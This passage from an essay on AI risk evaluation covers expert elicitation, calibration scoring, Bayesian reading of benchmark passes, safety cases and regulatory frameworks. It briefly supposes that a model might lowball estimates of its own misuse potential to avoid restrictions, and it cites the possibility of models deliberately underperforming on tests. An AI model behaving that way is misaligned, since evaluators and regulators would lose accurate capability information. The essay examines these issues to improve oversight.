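Testing forecasts of rare events takes far more questions than these tournaments contain. Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 1% chance and another gives each 0.1%. The difference matters because a tenfold error in the probability changes expected harm tenfold. If the 1% figure is right, there is still a 37% chance that 99 questions pass without a disaster. It takes about 300 such questions without a disaster before the 1% figure looks doubtful at the usual 5% level.

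Many of the quantities in a risk model can never be checked against an outcome. Lorenz and Fritz point out that an attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions is a rate, and that a single attack is consistent with a wide range of rates. Human experts face the same difficulty, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer them. But specialists with different careers are more likely to make different mistakes, and the analyst can take their disagreement as a warning. If five language-model personas agree on a wrong answer, the analyst gets no such warning, and no later event will correct the error.

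### A model judging models like itself

Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates for eight scenarios in SaferAI's study, and its own Cybench score set the level that the study treated as the current state of the art. It was therefore estimating how much criminals would gain from an AI about as good at hacking puzzles as itself.

This could bias the answers. Training a model to refuse criminals might lead it to understate how much it could help them, while training text full of enthusiasm about AI might lead it to exaggerate it. More worryingly, a capable model might deliberately give low figures to avoid restrictions on its use. Neither study provides evidence of that. Sonnet 4.5's low quantities are consistent with such a bias, but Opus 4.1's very high ones are not, and ordinary differences in judgment explain both.

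The conflict of interest is like that of a company testing its own product, except that an analyst can experiment on the estimator. The analyst can ask the same question several times, describing the criminals' AI as the estimator itself, a competitor's model or an unnamed system, to see whether the description changes the answer. Using models from several companies would also help, but it would not remove a bias they all share.

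Human experts could also make the estimates where the conflict and the known errors would matter most. These are the few open-ended quantities in each SaferAI scenario, such as the number of groups, the number of attempts they make and the damage per attack. A model would then estimate the many step probabilities. This would save most of the experts' time, but it assumes that the close agreement about probabilities in the ransomware scenario would also hold for attacks that no human panel has yet judged.

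## What would justify a claim that a test indicates danger

Expert estimates are most useful to a decision maker when they support a definite claim. Murray and colleagues give an example of the kind they want: if a model scores above a certain level on a benchmark, expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion, with 90% confidence. Such a claim depends on several premises, and each needs its own evidence. For criminals building malware, they are:

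| Premise | Evidence that would support it | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the skill that the puzzles test | Success on new puzzles it cannot have seen | It remembers published solutions |
| The skill works on real targets | Results on realistic networks or real products | Real networks have people defending them |
| Criminals can make use of the skill | An uplift trial with people of similar ability | They misapply the model's advice |
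| Lack of this skill was holding them back | Case files on failed projects | Most projects fail because the group breaks up |
| The added harm is more than society should tolerate | A risk model, and a limit set beforehand | Harm barely rises above the baseline |

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to write out such an argument, though for the opposite claim, that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The method comes from industries such as nuclear energy and aviation. In the paper's example, the developer argues that its model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Testers give the model one set of hacking puzzles about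 finding flaws and another about exploiting them, then compare its scores with those of people at each level.

The template separates the choice of puzzles from the choice of pass mark. A developer could choose very realistic puzzles but set a pass mark that a beginner with a search engine can reach. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set the mark by testing people, but they also accept experts' estimates of how well each kind of attacker would do. They don't specify how to question those experts or check their answers.

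The template's conclusion no longer holds for leading models in cybersecurity, since GPT-6 Astra has built working attacks on a real browser and a real operating system. But reversing the argument doesn't make a good case for danger. A model that can't write a working program can't write malware, so failing a basic programming test is strong evidence of safety, while passing it is hardly any evidence of danger.

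### How far a result should move an estimate

Bayes' rule shows how far a test result should move an estimate. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if unrestricted access to it would raise criminals' success with malware from 25% to at least 50%, and as harmless if the effect would be smaller. Before the test, experts give a new model a 10% chance of being dangerous. They also think that 90% of dangerous models would pass. The rule is:

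P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

The overall chance of a pass, P(pass), depends on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models that pass. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 90 of those would pass. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, 270 of the 900 harmless models would pass as well, so 90 of the 360 models that pass would be dangerous, or 25%. Other false-alarm rates give different answers:

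| Share of harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 14% | 3% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, so the result doesn't help distinguish them. Popular benchmarks move towards this row as models improve, as Cybench has.

Experts may agree that a dangerous model would pass a test but disagree about false alarms, in which a harmless model passes. In the Cybench pilot, Group A put criminals' success at about 72% with a model that solves the hardest puzzle, while Group B put it at 38%, which is a false alarm under the 50% definition. Biology may offer an actual example. Models that matched top virologists on a written test gave novices no measurable help with the core laboratory tasks, although that trial was too small to rule out an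 effect.

The disagreement can change what a developer should do. Suppose restricting a model would cost $200 million, and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model is dangerous and none if it isn't. Restricting it is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20%. If the model passes the test, the developer should restrict it at a false-alarm rate of 30%, but not at 60%.

Passing a second test adds less evidence of danger than it seems to, because a harmless model that solves one set of puzzles will probably solve a similar set too. If dangerous models pass each test 90% of the time and harmless models pass 30% of the time, each pass triples the odds of danger, and two passes would raise the chance from 10% to 50%, but only if the tests were independent. A different kind of evidence, such as an uplift trial, adds more than another benchmark.

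### Why ruling danger out needs different evidence

A fail is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely fail. In the example, 10% of them do. With a 30% false-alarm rate, if the real figure were 40%, the chance of danger after a fail would rise from 2% to 6%, while the chance after a pass would fall only from 25% to 18%. Someone who wants to rule out danger should therefore mostly look for reasons why a dangerous model might fail.

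Goemans and colleagues discuss several ways a test can understate a model's abilities. Testers may not try hard enough, for example by giving the model poor tools or too few attempts. A state may have better training data than the testers and so get better performance from the same model. A model might also deliberately underperform, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models. They add that a company under commercial pressure may choose tasks its model does badly on. Expert estimates of what criminals could do with the model address none of these problems. Independent testers with full access to the model could address most of them.

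The argument also needs every part to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a fragment of the cyber template with seven components. They found that 95% confidence in the whole fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 90% confidence in each, the whole fragment would be 48% likely to hold. They doubt that anyone can reach 99.3% on judgments about uncertain future events. Two separate arguments for the same conclusion would help. If each had an 80% chance of being sound and their flaws were unrelated, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was sound.

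Barrett and colleagues also distinguish the probability inside a claim from confidence in the argument for it. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of a billion-dollar attack is 1%, and a reader is 90% confident in the argument. If the reader would put the chance at 20% should the argument prove wrong, her overall estimate is:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

When experts estimate that a risk is very low, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that their argument is wrong. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the reasoning behind it, however precisely they state it.

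Precaution requires much less confidence than a claim of danger. If each of the five premises about malware has an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 33%. That would be a poor basis for announcing that a model is dangerous, but it is well above the 20% at which restricting the model becomes worthwhile in the example.

Ruling danger out has also become harder. According to the post for METR about the Active Site trial, biology benchmarks until recently helped companies rule out risks because models did worse than experts, but models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks. Anthropic (2026) reported a similar problem in February with its threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling out that the model had reached it required assessments "more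 subjective than we would like".

### Expert judgment in safety cases, company policies and rules

Safety cases rely heavily on expert judgment but seldom include a way to test it. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) take the number of attempts, the damage per success and other key figures from surveys of specialists, and they list only "Expert assessment" as evidence for several claims. Barrett and colleagues, who knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in an AI safety case, propose a Delphi panel of language models, partly because other people can repeat it. Repeatability is useful, but a panel can make the same mistake each time it is run.

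*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) describes another Delphi-based procedure, in which assessors "recalibrate" by comparing their estimates and reasons to reduce extreme differences. Unlike Cooke's calibration, this does not compare the estimates with true answers. The framework does encourage assessors to state their prior probabilities when they use detailed probabilistic models, which makes a dispute like the one over false alarms easier to find.

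Nobody appears to have published a full classical-model study of AI evaluations, in which human specialists answer calibration questions, receive scores and then judge what a test result implies. Lorenz and Fritz describe performance weighting as standard in high-stakes fields, but the main AI studies have used Delphi or IDEA without it. The closest study, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), applies Cooke's weights to language models. The weights gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. The study addresses which model's answers to trust, so its results don't show what a benchmark score means for harm.

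European rules allow structured elicitation but do not require it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must estimate the probability and severity of harm for each major risk. They may express the estimate as a probability distribution or as a label such as "moderate". The Code lists expert panels and forecasts among the methods they can use to gather information.

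One provision requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must take account of uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This gives companies a good reason to record their assessments in a form that events could contradict, and to check them against what happened, because otherwise they can't know how accurate those assessments were. For example, if a company found that its experts' 90% intervals had contained the true value only half the time, it would have a numerical reason to widen the margin.

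Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also relies on judgment. One of its thresholds covers systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is low. The policy's main text includes no scored elicitation. This approach leaves useful flexibility while the science is changing, but Murray and colleagues rightly object that predictions worded with "significantly" are very hard to prove wrong.

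One company's approach can spread. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. If companies began publishing scored estimates, legislators would have something specific to copy.

### Calibration questions for AI harm

To score experts on this task, an analyst needs questions with known or forthcoming answers that resemble the real question. There are four plausible sources:

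| Source | Example | Likeness to the target question |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished uplift trials | How many of the 80 participants with AI completed the task? | High, because people use a model to do real work |
| Realistic simulated networks | In how many of ten attempts will a model that solves 90% of the puzzles take over the network? | Fairly high for the model's skill, but no criminals take part |
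| Incident counts | How many companies will report ransomware attacks next quarter? | High for the baseline, low for what AI adds |
| Transfer between benchmarks | What will a model that scores 70% on one hacking test score on another? | Low, because both are proxy tasks |

Uplift trials are the best source because they measure the success rate both with and without the model. They are also the scarcest, and questions about a single trial overlap, as they did for the laboratory trial. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, twelve questions provide about as much information as two independent ones.

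*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) reports simulations with eight experts answering 20 related questions. Correcting the accuracy scores for dependence did not improve the weights. In one setting where half of the experts were badly calibrated, performance weighting reduced the error on new questions, compared with equal weighting, by 17% without the correction and 14% with it. Optimising the weights gave nearly all the influence to one or two experts under every scoring method. An analyst could reasonably use the corrected scores to decide how far to trust a panel and still choose the weights in another way.

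Simulated networks could test judgments about false alarms directly. An analyst could ask how many of the next 15 models that fail to take over the network will have passed the puzzle test. The share that passed would be the false-alarm rate, with taking over the network standing in for real danger. If nine of the 15 had passed, the rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 80%. That would count against an expert who had confidently said 30%. The models would need to come from several companies, because versions of one model would largely repeat the same result.

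Incident counts are plentiful and concern real criminals, but an expert can predict them well by following the trend, without knowing how much AI contributes. Better data may come from AI companies. The European Code suggests that they collect information on breaches of their models' usage rules and on the incidents that follow. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports a meeting in July 2026 about using such real-world information to complement pre-release tests. A question about how many confirmed break-ins next quarter will involve a particular model would bear much more directly on AI's contribution than a question about all ransomware.

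Benchmark transfer should be a last resort, since the simulated panels could predict scores well and still disagree widely about attacks.

The format of the calibration questions also matters. Hanea and Nane argue that they should have exactly the same form as the questions of interest, because skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. This is a concern here because experts must judge how harm depends on a test score. The calibration questions should therefore include conditions, as the network question in the table does, and ask about models on both sides of the pass mark.

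### Whether any answered question resembles a catastrophe

Critics can object that none of these questions is about anything like a catastrophe. An expert who knows a great deal about ordinary ransomware may know nothing about whether someone will release a worm that causes $10 billion in damage. Even accurate forecasts of the laboratory trial gave little guidance on the risk of a deadly outbreak.

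Cooke's general reply to critics of his method starts from principles that he thinks any rational person could accept: the process should be open to scrutiny, estimates should be tested against facts, the method should encourage experts to say what they believe, and nobody should prejudge the experts. He argues that someone who accepts these principles but rejects a method that follows them "incurs a burden of proof" to name a further condition that the method violates. Hanea and Nane know of nobody who has done so.

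A bad score on test questions is a good reason to doubt an expert's estimates of harm from AI. If her 90% intervals contain the truth only four times in ten on questions about hackers and networks, there is little reason to expect her intervals for a catastrophe to be better, and anyone who wants to ignore the scores should explain why.

The reply is weaker when an analyst wants to give extra weight to an expert with good scores. Critics can then insist that the calibration questions resemble the question of interest. The classical model already assumes they do, and Hanea and Nane's own doubts about whether skill carries over support the critics. The scores are also almost no help in judging how well an expert understands extreme outcomes. On 15 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect fewer than one answer above her 95% quantiles, so the test can't show whether she understands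 one-in-a-thousand events.

Analysts should break the catastrophe into steps and score experts on the steps where their answers can be checked. They could test judgments about whether a model can take over a realistic network, and perhaps about how quickly companies install patches. They have no comparable way to test a judgment about whether a criminal group would be reckless enough to release the worm, so they should label that estimate as untested and show how the overall risk estimate changes when it varies.

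### A defensible study

In a study of what passing a hacking test means for criminals' malware projects, the organisers would first fix the wording by specifying the criminals' skill, the target company's defences, the time allowed, how much access they have to the model, and what counts as a success. They would also define a pass, for example as solving a puzzle in at least eight of ten attempts. The pilot's experts had to ask about several of these details during the workshop.

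The main question should ask for a quantity, such as how many of 100 projects would succeed, because the classical model's scoring works best with quantities. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing such questions with yes-or-no questions, which need many more calibration questions for reliable scores. The organisers can still calculate a probability of danger from the panel's answers. If more than 50 successes would count as dangerous, and the panel puts a quarter of its combined distribution above 50, it gives the AI model a 25% chance of being dangerous.

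Each expert would give one distribution for a model that passes, one for a model that fails and one for a model whose result is unknown. The facilitator can then check that the three are consistent. For example, an expert who puts the chance of danger at 10% when the result is unknown and 25% after a pass must put it below 10% after a fail. If she keeps it at 10%, the facilitator should ask her to reconsider.

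A panel of 12 to 16 could include people who investigate break-ins, people who study criminal groups, testers of AI models and some superforecasters. Two groups could discuss the questions separately and then exchange their arguments, which the pilot's groups had no chance to do. The panel would answer at least 15 calibration questions, with no more than a few from any single trial or benchmark.

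The organisers should publish the weighting rule before they see any answers, so that they can't try several rules and publish whichever result they like best. One reasonable rule would exclude experts with a statistical accuracy below 0.01 and weight the rest equally, which avoids relying on small differences between scores. If too few experts passed, the organisers would report that the panel had failed the test.

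Afterwards they would publish the questions, the reasons and every expert's answers from both rounds, without names. They should also report how much the experts disagreed. Suppose half the panel puts the false-alarm rate at 30% and the other half at 60%. The average, 45%, implies an 18% chance of danger after a pass, just below the 20% at which restriction becomes worthwhile. A reader who saw only the 18% would not know that half the panel's answers implied the opposite decision.

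The result also needs an expiry date. Six months would be reasonable, or sooner if models begin to solve every task the panel considered or if defences change a lot. The European Code already requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification for releasing a model would no longer hold, and Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months. The panel judges test results rather than a particular model, so it can finish before the next model exists. A company that waited until the model was ready would probably have too little time.

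### Who chooses the experts and the tolerable risk

The choice of panel can decide the result. If nine of 12 experts put the false-alarm rate at 30% and three put it at 60%, the chance of danger after a pass is 21%. If three say 30% and nine say 60%, it is 16%. An organiser who knew the experts' published views could choose a panel that puts the result on either side of the 20% line, without changing anyone's answers.

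A developer should not choose the panel alone, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose the tasks alone. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Anthropic selects outside reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. These reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the people doing the review must have no close personal relationships with its staff.

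These are sensible rules, but full external review is mandatory only when the company has substantially redacted a report on a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers comment on the company's reasoning after it has reached its conclusions, whereas panellists would give their estimates before anyone knew the result.

Few specialists are free of conflicts of interest. Some work for AI companies, some sell security products and others lead organisations that raise money by warning about these risks. Excluding them all would leave a panel with little knowledge of the subject. The organisers could instead publish each member's interests and recalculate the result without those who have the most to gain. Calibration scores offer some protection too, because an expert can't earn a good score through reputation or loyalty. But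 whoever writes the calibration questions can still favour one side, so an independent body should write them.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators of AI models should be. A record of scored estimates would be a useful qualification, especially since experience and reputation have been poor guides to accuracy.

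The experts should not decide how much risk is tolerable. Two people can agree that a model has a 14% chance of being dangerous and disagree about whether to release it, because one puts more value on its benefits. Goemans and colleagues treat the question of tolerable risk as a separate moral one and leave it outside their safety case. The European Code lets each company define its own criteria for acceptable risk, as long as it justifies them.

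That arrangement gives the choice to a party with a large stake in the answer. In the earlier example, the company would pay the $200 million cost of restricting the model, while other people would suffer most of the $1 billion of harm. If the company counted only its own losses, it might never restrict the model, however likely the danger. A public authority could set the limit, as the aviation regulator does for aircraft failures. It should do so before the panel reports, so that nobody can choose a limit just above the panel's estimate.
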